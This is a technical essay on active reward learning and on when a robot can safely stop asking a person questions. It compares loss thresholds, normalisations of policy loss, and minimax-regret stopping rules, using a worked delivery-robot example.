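# When to stop asking: loss thresholds for ending the active learning of safe policies

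## The problem of knowing when enough has been asked

Active reward learning is a group of methods in which a machine learns what a person wants by asking them. The machine requests a demonstration, a correction or a choice between two options, and uses the answers to estimate a numerical score for how good different outcomes are to that person. It then plans its behaviour to score well. The approach suits tasks such as driving or setting a table, which most people can do but few could write down as a formula.

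Every answer takes up somebody's time, so at some point the machine has to stop asking and act on what it has learned. The problem is knowing when that is safe. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients from their beds by watching people do it. Before putting it on a ward, the hospital would want a figure for how far its way of lifting might fall short of the best way, by the standards of the people who taught it. If the figure is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations until the shortfall is, with high confidence, within an allowed margin.

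That margin is a loss threshold. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) would rather have the robot than the teacher decide when it has seen enough, because people often find it hard to tell whether what a robot has learned matches what they meant. To decide this, the robot needs a way to measure its own performance against a standard it has never seen.

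### A robot with two routes

Most of this work describes the machine's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP lists the states the system can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and where the system starts. It also has a reward function, which attaches a number to states or actions, and a discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action.

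Much of what follows uses the example of a delivery robot that has to cross a yard. The short route takes 10 steps and crosses one wet patch, while the long route takes 16 steps and stays dry. Each step adds a penalty of 1, and crossing the patch adds a further penalty of w, which measures how much the robot's owner minds it getting wet. She has never put a number on this, so the robot starts with only the information that w is between 0 and 20.

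A policy is a rule for what the system does in each state. For the robot, it is a choice of route. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects. In many formulations, a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a reward twenty steps ahead counts about 36% as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. The delivery ends after at most 16 steps, so it needs no discounting, and the returns are the summed costs, −(10 + w) for the short route and −16 for the long one. If the starting state or the results of actions are uncertain, the expected return is the average over the possible outcomes.

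Policy loss, which many papers call regret or expected value difference, is the expected return of the best policy under a given reward function minus that of the policy being evaluated. The two routes break even at w = 6. The short route has a loss of w − 6 when w is above 6, and the long route has a loss of 6 − w when w is below 6. If the true w is 5.8, for example, the short route is better by 0.2. Stopping is hard because a route's loss depends on w, and the robot does not know the true w.

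### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy with a high return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. Suppose the owner carries a parcel across the yard herself and takes the short route. If she chose well, w is at most 6, but 0, 3 and 5.9 would all explain her choice.

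*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which brought the problem into machine learning, used the term degeneracy for the fact that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Some of these functions are trivial. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a reward of zero everywhere always fits because it makes every policy optimal. Others are sensible but lead to different behaviour in other situations. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a person who sets a vase down in the middle of a table. She may want it in the middle, anywhere on the table, or above a cup that happened to be there, and the robot finds out which only when somebody moves the cup.

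*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that more data cannot always solve this problem. If two reward functions produce exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Likewise, comparisons between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) cannot distinguish two reward functions that rank all trajectories alike. One well-known way to produce such indistinguishable reward functions is potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. In the yard, where γ is 1, this could mean adding 3 to the robot's reward for entering a certain square and subtracting 3 for leaving it. The two changes cancel, so every route through the yard has the same total reward as before.

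Ambiguity about the reward function does no harm if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues formalise this by defining a source of data as good enough for a purpose when any two reward functions it cannot distinguish give the same answer for that purpose. If the robot has established that w is between 0 and 6 and only has to pick a route, it can stop asking, because the short route is best or tied for best throughout that range. It would have to keep asking if the owner wanted to know how much to pay for a rubber mat to cover the patch, because that depends on where w falls within the range.

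### Putting probabilities on rewards

People also make mistakes, so a demonstration can't rule out any reward function for certain. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposes treating the expert's actions as evidence. In its motivating example, a problem with four states, the expert's policy makes equal sense with the reward in any of three states. Because there is too little information to identify one reward function, the method computes a probability for each.

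The method needs a prior, meaning a distribution over reward functions before any evidence, and a likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed action under each reward function. The usual likelihood is a softmax:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), with the sum running over all actions b.

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return, under reward function R, of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally from then on. Better actions are more probable, and a slightly worse action is only slightly less probable. The rationality parameter β controls how strongly the person favors better actions, from acting at random at β = 0 to always picking the best action in the limit as β grows. Some papers write c for β, and many call such a person Boltzmann-rational. The reward posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihoods of all the actions seen so far, rescaled to total 1.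 For realistic problems nobody can write out this distribution, so programs draw a sample of reward functions from it.

The yard example is small enough to work out by hand. The probability that the owner takes the short route is 1 / (1 + exp(β(w − 6))). If every w from 0 to 20 is equally likely at first, there is a 30% chance that w is below 6 and the short route is right. Now she takes the short route once. With β = 1, the chance that w is below 6 rises to about 88%. With β = 0 it stays at 30%, because her choice doesn't depend on w, and with a very large β it approaches 100%. The same evidence gives these different results because the assumption about the owner differs. β = 1 is not an especially pessimistic assumption. It implies that an owner whose true w is 5.8 takes the wrong route 45% of the time, because the routes differ so little at that value. Papers in this field usually take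 β as known, and Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they do so in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Ramachandran and Amir also separated two uses for the posterior. One is reward learning, where the aim is to estimate the reward function and the error is the distance between the estimate and the truth. The other is apprenticeship learning, where the aim is to behave well and the error is policy loss. A stopping rule has to be based on one of these errors, and for a robot about to be deployed it should be policy loss.

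### The loop, and six questions to the owner

Active methods put these parts together in a cycle:

1. Ask the person a question.
2. Update the range or the distribution of possible reward functions with the answer.
3. Choose a policy in the light of what remains possible.
4. Compute a bound on that policy's loss.
5. Stop if the bound is no higher than the threshold ε; otherwise go back to the first step.

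Brown and colleagues run this loop with a bound that holds at a chosen probability. Trinh and colleagues illustrate the idea on a small grid where white squares carry a small penalty and red ones a large penalty that the robot has to discover. After two demonstrations the robot still lacks strong evidence of how the colours compare, so it keeps asking. After two more it has enough evidence to stop.

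A simpler version is enough for the delivery robot. Each query asks "is w above b?", where b is the midpoint of the range still possible for w. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use queries of nearly the same form, reasoning that a yes or no is easier to give than a number. We assume for now that the owner answers without error. After each answer, the robot calculates the largest loss each route could incur anywhere in the remaining range and picks the route with the smaller maximum. That smaller maximum is the minimax regret when the robot must choose one route outright. At the start, the short route could lose as much as 20 − 6 = 14 and the long route as much as 6 − 0 = 6, so the robot picks the long route and the bound on its loss is 6.

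| Query | Answer | Range left for w | Route chosen | Worst-case loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 to 20 | long | 6 | 0.2 |
| 1. Above 10? | no | 0 to 10 | short | 4 | 0 |
| 2. Above 5? | yes | 5 to 10 | long | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3. Above 7.5? | no | 5 to 7.5 | long | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4. Above 6.25? | no | 5 to 6.25 | short | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5. Above 5.625? | yes | 5.625 to 6.25 | short | 0.25 | 0 |
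| 6. Above 5.9375? | no | 5.625 to 5.9375 | short | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, the robot stops after the second answer and takes the long route, which is worse than the right one by only 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it stops after the fourth answer and takes the right route. Here a loss of 1 equals one extra step. Most reward functions have no unit this easy to interpret, so many papers use a normalised loss, expressed as a share of some reference amount.

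The last two columns of the table show that the true loss was never above 0.2, even before the first question, while the bound started thirty times higher and took six answers to reach zero. Most of the questioning went into proving how good the policy was, and very little of it improved the deliveries. Regan and Boutilier saw the same thing on randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each. Their best method had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 queries on average, but needed many more, though still fewer than 100 in all, to prove that the policy was optimal.

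The second answer cut the bound from 4 to 1, but it also moved the robot from the right route to the wrong one. It ruled out all the values of w at which the long route would do really badly, and left open values at which the short route would lose 4. A bound limits how large the loss can be, so it can improve even when the actual loss gets slightly worse.

### Why a budget or a narrow range is not enough

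Many current methods use a cruder rule and stop when the query budget runs out. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare pairs of treatment outcomes, and the procedure ends after a fixed number of comparisons that reflects how much time they have. The algorithm in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also runs until it reaches a query budget. Even Bajgar and colleagues, who aim for a policy whose regret is bounded with high probability, describe the basic task as querying until the demonstration budget is gone.

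A stopping rule that ignored budgets would be useless in a clinic. But a budget measures how much time the person had to give, and the remaining loss depends on what she said. Three queries bring the delivery robot's bound down to 1. If the robot had started with a range of 0 to 200 for the same patch and the same owner, three queries would have narrowed the range to 0 to 25, but the bound would still be 6, where it started. Counting queries doesn't distinguish the two cases. Similarly, the third query in the table halved the range without lowering the bound.

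Stopping when little uncertainty about the reward remains seems like a better idea. Much of active learning already chooses questions to reduce that uncertainty. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm picks the pair of trajectories that is expected to give the most information about the person's reward weights, the numbers that represent how much she cares about each aspect of the task. Stopping once the weights are nearly certain seems a natural extension of this approach.

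A robot can be very uncertain about rewards without risking a worse policy, or only slightly uncertain and still risk one. If w lies between 0 and 5, the range is five units wide, but the short route cannot lose anything. If w lies between 5.5 and 6.5, the range is only one unit wide, but either route might lose 0.5. That loss is small for one delivery, but over a thousand deliveries on a fixed route it could add up to the equivalent of 500 extra steps. Bajgar and colleagues give a similar case, in which one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the only alternative is worth 1. Finding out whether it is 5 or 7 might interest somebody studying the person's preferences, but it would never change what the robot does.

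Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The first always chose the reward with the widest range, and the second chose the one whose range mattered most to the policies in contention. By the end of questioning, the first method had shrunk the total length of the reward ranges to 15.6% of the original, and the second only to 67.8%. Yet the second reduced the worst-case loss faster, and to zero, without ever asking about most of the rewards. Anyone who judged progress by remaining uncertainty would have picked the wrong method, and would have kept the second one asking long after it had a provably optimal policy.

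In *Ask to Learn*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) reach the same view from a different problem, in which the queries go to a simulator and no human preferences are involved. They argue that finding a good policy requires settling the comparisons between plausible alternatives, not knowing every reward equally well. Brown and colleagues make the complaint specific to IRL. They object that an earlier method asked for help wherever the person's likely action was most uncertain, ignoring which policy the robot would actually use and how much was at stake in each state. The method also had no meaningful stopping point.

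A posterior can also be narrow around the wrong value. Merker and colleagues describe a person teaching a robot to carry a knife through a cluttered kitchen. She keeps the knife well clear of the hot stove but, because her attention is limited, is inconsistent about keeping it away from people. A robot that takes her demonstrations at face value treats this lapse as a preference. Their method detects the neglected features and makes the robot's belief about them flat again before it starts asking questions. A loss bound alone doesn't protect against this problem, because it is usually computed from the same posterior.

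Sometimes further queries cannot help. In the setting that Zhang and colleagues study, the learner chooses which situation to ask about, but a collaborator with fixed habits chooses the action, and the simulator reveals only what follows from that action. If the collaborator never tries some action in some situation, the learner can never find out more about that action there. They call the result a certification limit, a level of accuracy that further queries cannot improve on. An owner who never takes the long route poses a similar problem for a robot that learns only by watching her. The five-step loop above ends only when the threshold is met, so in such a case the robot would repeat it indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm also stops when it reaches the certification limit, but it then guarantees only the accuracy it could reach, which may be worse than the accuracy its user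 asked for.

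## Stating the loss in units a person can set a limit on

With a threshold of 0.5, the delivery robot stopped after four answers. That threshold meant half an extra step, because the penalty for each step was 1. Suppose another programmer had set the penalty for a step at 0.1 and scaled down the penalty for the patch to match. The owner's preferences and the best route would be the same, but every loss would be a tenth as large. The bound after the first answer would be 0.4 instead of 4, so the robot would stop there, three questions earlier. The limit would have risen from half a step to five steps without anyone intending it.

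Brown and Niekum point out that multiplying the reward weights by any positive number leaves the best policy unchanged but can move the loss anywhere between zero and infinity. Trinh and colleagues call a threshold in raw reward units "uninterpretable" for this reason. The obvious remedy is to divide the loss by a quantity that scales with it, and most of the difficulty is in choosing that quantity.

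### Which changes to the reward are harmless

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) lists the three changes to a reward function that leave the ranking of all policies intact: multiplying by a positive number, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Moving reward between outcomes leaves every expected return unchanged, and shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Policy loss is the difference between two returns, so only multiplication changes it. However, shaping can also change the loss when it is expressed as a percentage, because the shift may remain in the denominator.

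A shift here means a constant added to the return of every policy, such as a bonus of 20 for each completed delivery. Adding a constant to the reward for each step is harmless in tasks that never end or always last equally long, because every policy then collects the same extra total. In other tasks it can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a small grid world where each step towards a goal has a reward of −1. Changing that reward to +1 makes it best to avoid the goal forever. The same problem arises in the yard, where adding 0.5 to the reward for each step changes the return to −(5 + w) for the short route and −8 for the long one. The break-even point for w falls from 6 to 3, so an owner whose w is 5.8 would get the long route instead of the short one.

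In the formulas below, V\* is the expected return of the best policy and V is the expected return of the policy being judged, both under the same candidate reward function.

### Fixing the size of the weights

One remedy is to allow only reward weights of a standard size. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1 (an L1 norm of 1), while Trinh and colleagues require their squares to add up to 1 (an L2 norm of 1). Either constraint removes the effect of rescaling and puts an upper limit on the loss. For example, if every feature lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, an L1 norm of 1 keeps the loss at or below 20.

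The result still has no everyday meaning, though, and normalizing can also change which route the robot picks. The yard has two weights, 1 for a step and w for the patch, so the L1 version divides the loss by 1 + w. A step is then worth 1/21 if w is 20, but 1 if w is 0. The short route's largest loss drops from 14 to 0.67, while the long route's stays at 6. Before its first question, a robot that wants the smallest worst-case loss would now pick the short route instead of the long one. The losses also depend on the units of the features. Measuring distance in tens of steps makes the divisor 10 + w and changes the two losses to 0.47 and 0.6.

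Fixed weights are a poor basis for a limit that an owner has to understand. They are good enough for Brown and colleagues' grid worlds, where they put randomly generated test problems on a roughly common scale.

### Dividing by the best policy's return

In an appendix on choosing a stopping condition, Brown and colleagues concede that a raw ε is hard to pick without context. They propose a percentage instead:

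normalised loss = (V\* − V) / V\*

Dividing the loss by the best policy's expected return expresses it as a percentage. If the bound on this percentage is 5%, then with high confidence the learned policy's expected return is within 5% of the best policy's. A person can set the stopping threshold ε at 5%, or at 1% if she is more averse to risk. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change the percentage, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

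Adding a constant to every return changes the ratio, and the formula also needs V\* to be positive. In the yard every return is negative. If w is 20, the short route loses 14 and the best return is −16, which gives a ratio of −0.875, so any positive threshold is met before the robot has asked anything. A larger loss makes the ratio more negative, so the worst policies pass most easily.

Adding a bonus to the robot's reward for each delivery corrects the sign, but the percentage then depends on the size of the bonus. The bonus doesn't change which route the owner prefers, or by how much. With a bonus of 20, the best return is 4 and the formula gives 350% for the same mistake. With a bonus of 100 it gives about 17%, and with a bonus of 16 it divides by zero.

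For tasks that involve only costs, *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) uses a version with the right sign, dividing the cost of the learned path by the cost of the best path and subtracting 1. The short route at w = 20 scores 30/16 − 1, or 87.5%. A fixed cost still distorts the figure. If loading the parcel adds 16 to both routes, the score falls to 44%. Such ratios suit quantities with a natural zero, such as fuel burned or money earned, provided everyone agrees on what to include in the total.

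### Dividing by the gap to a random policy

Trinh and colleagues avoid the problem of the zero point by putting a difference in the denominator as well:

normalised loss = (V\* − V) / (V\* − V_random)

V_random is the expected return of a policy that picks every action with equal probability. Rescaling or shifting the returns does not change the score. A score of 0 means the policy is as good as the best one, 1 means it is as bad as random behaviour, and 0.5 means it has half the regret of random behaviour. Trinh and colleagues treat anything above 0.5 as unreasonable and test thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

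In the yard, however, this measure ignores how many steps a wrong choice loses. If the robot's only decision is which of the two routes to take, the random policy is a coin flip, which on average loses half the difference between them. The wrong route loses the whole difference, so it scores 200% whether that difference is 0.2 of a step or 14 steps, and the right route scores 0. Any percentage below 200 that the owner chooses therefore limits only the chance of a wrong choice. A robot that had to meet her limit for every remaining value of w would ask all six questions in the earlier table, even if she would happily have given up a whole step to avoid four of them.

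The comparison also depends heavily on what "random" means. The random policy could instead choose a random direction at every square until it arrived, at an average cost of 200. The gap at w = 20 would then be 184, and taking the short route would score 8% instead of 200%. The measure is most useful for comparing several tasks on one scale when the tasks are long, involve many decisions, and random behaviour is reliably terrible under every plausible reward function.

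Skalse, Motwani and colleagues normalize the loss by the gap between the best and worst policies, which gives a score between 0 and 1. This has the same flaw in the yard, where every wrong choice scores 100%. To handle reward functions under which all policies are equally good and the gap is zero, they multiply the other side of the inequality by the gap instead of dividing the loss by it. The rule "loss ≤ ε × gap" still works at the break-even point, where the ratio would be 0/0.

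### Improvement over an existing policy

Sometimes a robot comes with a default policy, and the owner mainly wants to know whether the new one is better. For this case Trinh and colleagues define the percentage improvement over a baseline:

improvement = (V − V_base) / V_base

This is a gain rather than a loss, so the robot needs a lower bound on it and stops asking when that bound passes the required improvement. As with division by V\*, rescaling the rewards cancels out, but shifting them does not. The sign problem is more dangerous here. Suppose the delivery robot's factory instructions are always to take the long route, and w is 20. Switching to the short route lowers the return from −16 to −30. The formula divides −14 by −16, so this drop counts as an 87.5% improvement.

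With positive returns the sign is right, but there may be a ceiling that the owner doesn't know about. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) includes a grid world in which the baseline earns 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Even a perfect policy improves on that baseline by only 50%, so a robot told to reach 60% would never stop asking. For its experiments on random problems, the same paper divides by the room for improvement:

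normalised improvement = (V − V_base) / (V\* − V_base)

A score of 0 means no better than the baseline, and 1 means as good as possible. Rescaling and shifting don't change the score. When the baseline is already very good, the denominator is tiny, so small shortfalls look large. According to the paper, a score of −0.5 against a strong baseline can still be good performance. In the yard, the long route is already best whenever w is above 6, so the formula divides by zero.

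An owner who only wants the new policy to be no worse than the old one does not need a unit for the loss. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) defines a safe policy as one guaranteed to perform at least as well as a given baseline. That condition depends only on the sign of V − V_base, and rescaling or shifting the values does not change that sign. But a policy can beat a bad baseline and still be far from what the owner wants.

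### Units from the task itself

In their table-setting experiment, Brown and colleagues point out that the threshold could be a placement error, the distance between where the person and the robot would put an object. Doubling the reward or adding a constant to it doesn't move the best spot, so the error in centimetres stays the same. Most people can say whether 3 centimetres matters. But distance doesn't always match policy loss. If the person is happy to have a vase anywhere on the table, placing it 40 centimetres from where they would put it causes no loss, while 3 centimetres may be too much near the edge.

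The loss can also be stated in money. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes a delivery game in which the experimenters converted rewards into US dollars for participants: reaching the destination was worth $50, and crossing an ordinary square cost $1. They could do this because they had written the reward function themselves. A robot that is still learning the reward function needs at least one item whose value everybody understands, so that it can express everything else in terms of that item.

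In the yard, a step can play this role. If k is the penalty for one step under the candidate reward function, then

loss in steps = (V\* − V) / k

Rescaling the rewards changes k in the same proportion, so the scale cancels, and a delivery bonus cancels when one route's value is subtracted from the other's. At w = 20, taking the short route is as bad for the owner as 14 extra steps, because the owner minds the patch as much as 20 steps and the short route saves 6. The table compares this unit with the others for a trivial mistake and a serious one. The two baseline measures use the route the robot should have taken as the baseline.

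| Measure | Rescaling | Shift | Long route when w = 5.8 | Short route when w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | changes it | no effect | 0.2 | 14 |
| Loss with L1 norm fixed at 1 | no effect | no effect | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Loss / best return | no effect | changes it | −1.3% | −87.5% |
| Cost / best cost − 1 | no effect | changes it | 1.3% | 87.5% |
| Loss / gap to coin flip | no effect | no effect | 200% | 200% |
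| Improvement / baseline return | no effect | changes it | +1.3% | +87.5% |
| Improvement / room for improvement | no effect | no effect | undefined | undefined |
| Extra steps' worth | no effect | no effect | 0.2 | 14 |

Extra steps are probably the best unit of loss for the yard, but they work only if the owner cares about steps. If she is in no hurry, k is close to zero and a modest dislike of wet parcels converts to thousands of steps. So the reference item has to matter under every reward function the robot still considers possible.

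### Average loss and the worst starting state

A robot rarely starts every task from the same place, so a limit on loss also has to specify which starting states it covers. Brown and Niekum average the return over a distribution of starting states before computing the loss, as do Trinh and colleagues. The stopping rule of Brown and colleagues is stricter because it computes a bound for each starting state separately and requires the largest bound to fall below ε.

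These can give very different answers. Suppose 99 deliveries in 100 leave from the front gate, where the robot takes the best route at a cost of 16. The other one leaves from a side gate, where its route costs 30 and the best one would cost 16. The average loss is 0.14 steps' worth, or 0.9% of the best cost, so the robot passes a 1% limit. The worst starting state has a loss of 14. The average would be exactly the same if the robot lost 1,400 steps' worth once in 10,000 deliveries, perhaps by driving into somebody. (Some outcomes should have a limit of their own, a subject for a later section.)

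In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner behaves just like one that has learned to go to the cheese, except in the few mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. They prove that if those mazes make up no more than a share ε of training, and returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a policy can be within ε of optimal on average and still pursue the wrong goal everywhere. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in one training maze in a hundred, a limit of 0.01 on average loss doesn't rule out the corner-seeking mouse. That mouse will fail in most of the mazes it meets later if most of them have the cheese elsewhere.

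The second theorem shows that if a policy's worst-case expected regret over the mazes is within ε of the smallest achievable, the policy stays within ε of optimal on average for any mixture of the same mazes, even one very unlike the training set. Both results assume a reliable reward signal for the true goal during training, so the failure comes entirely from averaging over situations, not from uncertainty about what the designer wants. A robot that learns by asking questions has both problems.

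Giving rare situations more weight in the average isn't always enough to make a rule based on that average pick a reliable policy. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) gives an example with six policies. One succeeds in every situation and has an average return of 75 under any weighting. The other five lack that guarantee, but each averages 80 when all situations are equally likely, and under any other weighting at least one of them averages 80 or more. A rule that picks the highest average therefore never picks the reliable policy.

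The same choice arises when comparing a policy with a baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) counts a policy as an improvement only if it does at least as well as the baseline from every state, so a policy that is much better from 99 states and slightly worse from one doesn't qualify.

An average is reasonable when the same person bears all the losses, each loss is small, and the mix of starting states in use is known. An owner with a thousand routine deliveries a year probably cares about the total. A per-state limit suits a hospital better, because a patient whom the robot lifts badly gains nothing from the 99 it lifted well. Such a limit is also safer when nobody knows which starting states will be common after deployment. However, it can keep the robot asking because of a single odd corner of the yard, even if no delivery will ever start there. Continuous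 tasks have too many states to check them all, so Brown and colleagues check a sample, which can miss a bad starting state.

Percentages cause one more problem when the limit applies to the worst starting state. Suppose the best route for one errand takes 2 steps and the robot's route takes 4, an excess of 100%. For a second errand, the best route takes 200 steps and the robot's takes 214, an excess of 7%. Under a 10% limit, the robot would have to ask its owner more questions about the first errand, where it loses 2 steps, but not about the second, where it loses 14. With a limit in steps, the second errand would determine whether the robot had to keep asking.

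## Limiting the loss under every reward still possible

Once the owner has chosen a unit and decided which starting states count, she still has to decide which reward functions the limit covers. The strictest choice is every reward function that her answers have not ruled out. The delivery robot already worked this way with its one unknown, w. Regan and Boutilier do the same for MDPs with many unknown rewards, and they build up the definition in three stages:

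1. The regret of a policy under one reward function is V\* − V, the policy loss defined earlier.
2. The maximum regret of a policy is its largest regret under any reward function in the feasible set, which contains every reward function consistent with the answers so far.
3. The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve.

This amounts to a game in which the robot picks a policy, and then an opponent who has seen it picks the feasible reward function under which that policy loses most. The robot keeps asking questions until the largest loss the opponent can cause is at most ε. *RIGA* (2023), which combines this kind of questioning with a genetic algorithm, points out that if ε is 0, the final policy is optimal for the person.

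The idea of stopping on a loss bound is older than some of the literature suggests. Wang and Boutilier used it when questioning people about one-off decisions in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003). Regan and Boutilier presented the MDP version at a conference in 2009 and posted it online in 2012. In 2018, Brown and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other work with a stopping condition based on an upper bound on performance loss. Unlike the earlier bounds, theirs relies on demonstrations and holds with a chosen probability.

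### Regret or guaranteed return

Maximin, a more familiar way to prepare for the worst, maximises the guaranteed return. In the yard, the long route always returns −16, while the short route could return as little as −30, so maximin picks the long route. It keeps doing so as long as w might be above 6. If the robot knew that w was between 0 and 7, maximin would still pick the long route to avoid a possible loss of 1, although the long route itself could lose 6. Minimax regret would pick the short route in that case.

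Maximin also gives the robot no useful signal for stopping. Over the six questions in the first table, the guaranteed return stays at −16 for five answers and then rises to −15.94, while the worst-case loss falls from 6 to 0.25 over the same five answers. The guaranteed return can be low because the robot has chosen badly or because every route is unpleasant, and regret counts only the loss from choosing badly.

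The choice of criterion also affects which questions to ask. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) design comparisons to help a homeless services agency choose a housing policy, and they find that the best comparisons change when the criterion switches from guaranteed utility (maximin) to regret. Maximin's main advantage is that it is easier to compute. Finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

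### Mixing the two routes

So far the robot has had to choose one route. Regan and Boutilier also allow policies that choose at random, and these can have a lower maximum regret. Suppose the robot takes the short route with probability p. Its expected loss is 14p at w = 20 and 6(1 − p) at w = 0. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.3, where both are 4.2. So before the first question, choosing at random lowers the bound from 6 to 4.2.

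| Range left for w | Bound with one route | Bound with mixing | Share of short trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 6 | 4.2 | 30% |
| 0 to 10 | 4 | 2.4 | 60% |
| 5 to 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 5 to 7.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 5 to 6.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5.625 to 6.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 60% |
| 5.625 to 5.9375 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.8, a robot that can mix routes stops after two answers instead of four. But its smaller bound applies to the average loss. If w is 20, the robot that starts without asking anything loses 14 on three deliveries in ten and nothing on the others. An owner with a thousand deliveries may accept that. For a decision made only once, the loss would be either 14 or nothing, so the one-route bound describes the risk better than the average of 4.2.

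The same mathematics appears in medicine and policy. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) studies how to choose treatments when hidden factors may have distorted the data. If the sign of the treatment's effect is certain, the minimax-regret policy is deterministic. If the effect could be positive or negative, the policy randomises to balance the two possible mistakes. Many planning methods exclude randomised policies. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) allows only deterministic ones, mainly because that leaves a finite number to search, but accepts that randomised policies might sometimes do better.

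### Computing the bound

With one unknown, the robot only has to check the two ends of the range. With 50, even a simple box of ranges has 2^50 corners, too many to check, so Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation.

They describe a policy by its visit frequencies, f(s, a), the total discounted probability of being in state s and taking action a. The expected return, written r·f, is the sum of each frequency times its reward. The return is therefore linear in the frequencies, and the conditions for a valid set of frequencies are also linear. Each answer to "is this reward at least b?" adds a linear constraint on the rewards.

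The first part of the method is a linear program, called the master program:

minimise δ, subject to δ ≥ r·g − r·f for every listed pair (r, g)

Each pair is one possible move by the opponent and consists of a reward function r and the visit frequencies g of a rival policy that does well under r. The master program finds the policy f that does best against the pairs on the list. The second part, the subproblem, searches the whole feasible set for the reward and rival policy that maximize f's regret. If this regret is higher than δ, the algorithm adds the pair to the list and runs the master program again.

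In the yard, with an empty list and δ not allowed below 0, the process could go like this:

| Round | Master's policy | δ | Most damaging reward and rival | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short route | 0 | w = 20, long route | 14 |
| 2 | long route | 0 | w = 0, short route | 6 |
| 3 | short route 30% of the time | 4.2 | either of the above | 4.2 |

The value of δ is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because the opponent may have better moves that are not on the list. The maximum regret in the last column is an upper bound, because it belongs to a policy the robot could use. When the two bounds are equal, as in round 3, they both equal the minimax regret. A robot that used only δ in round 2 would report a loss of 0 for a route whose loss could be 6.

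### When the search misses a rival

The subproblem is the slow part, because the reward and the rival policy are both unknown and the formula multiplies them. Regan and Boutilier solve it exactly with a mixed-integer program, which combines continuous variables with yes-or-no ones. For larger problems they relax the subproblem, which is faster but can miss the most damaging pair of reward and rival policy. The loop may then end too early, leaving only a lower bound on the minimax regret. That bound is good enough for choosing questions but unsafe for deciding when to stop, because a bound that is too low can lead to accepting a bad policy. If the bound were too high, the person would just have to answer some extra questions.

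This can happen if the yard has a third route, which takes 12 steps and crosses the edge of the patch, for a total penalty of 12 + 0.4w. If the search leaves this route out, the bound still falls to 0 after the sixth answer. The robot then wrongly concludes that its policy is optimal and takes the short route, with a penalty of 15.8. The third route's penalty would have been 14.32, so the robot loses nearly 1.5 steps' worth on every delivery.

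*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) shows how to limit this error. The opponent can always choose its rival from the policies that are optimal under at least one feasible reward function, which the paper calls nondominated, so the search can use a list of them. If the list is incomplete, the computed minimax regret is too low by at most e, the largest amount by which the list's best policy can fall short of the true best under any feasible reward function. The safe rule is to stop only when the computed regret plus e is within the threshold. In the yard, e is 1.56 after the sixth answer, so a robot with a threshold of 0.5 would not stop.

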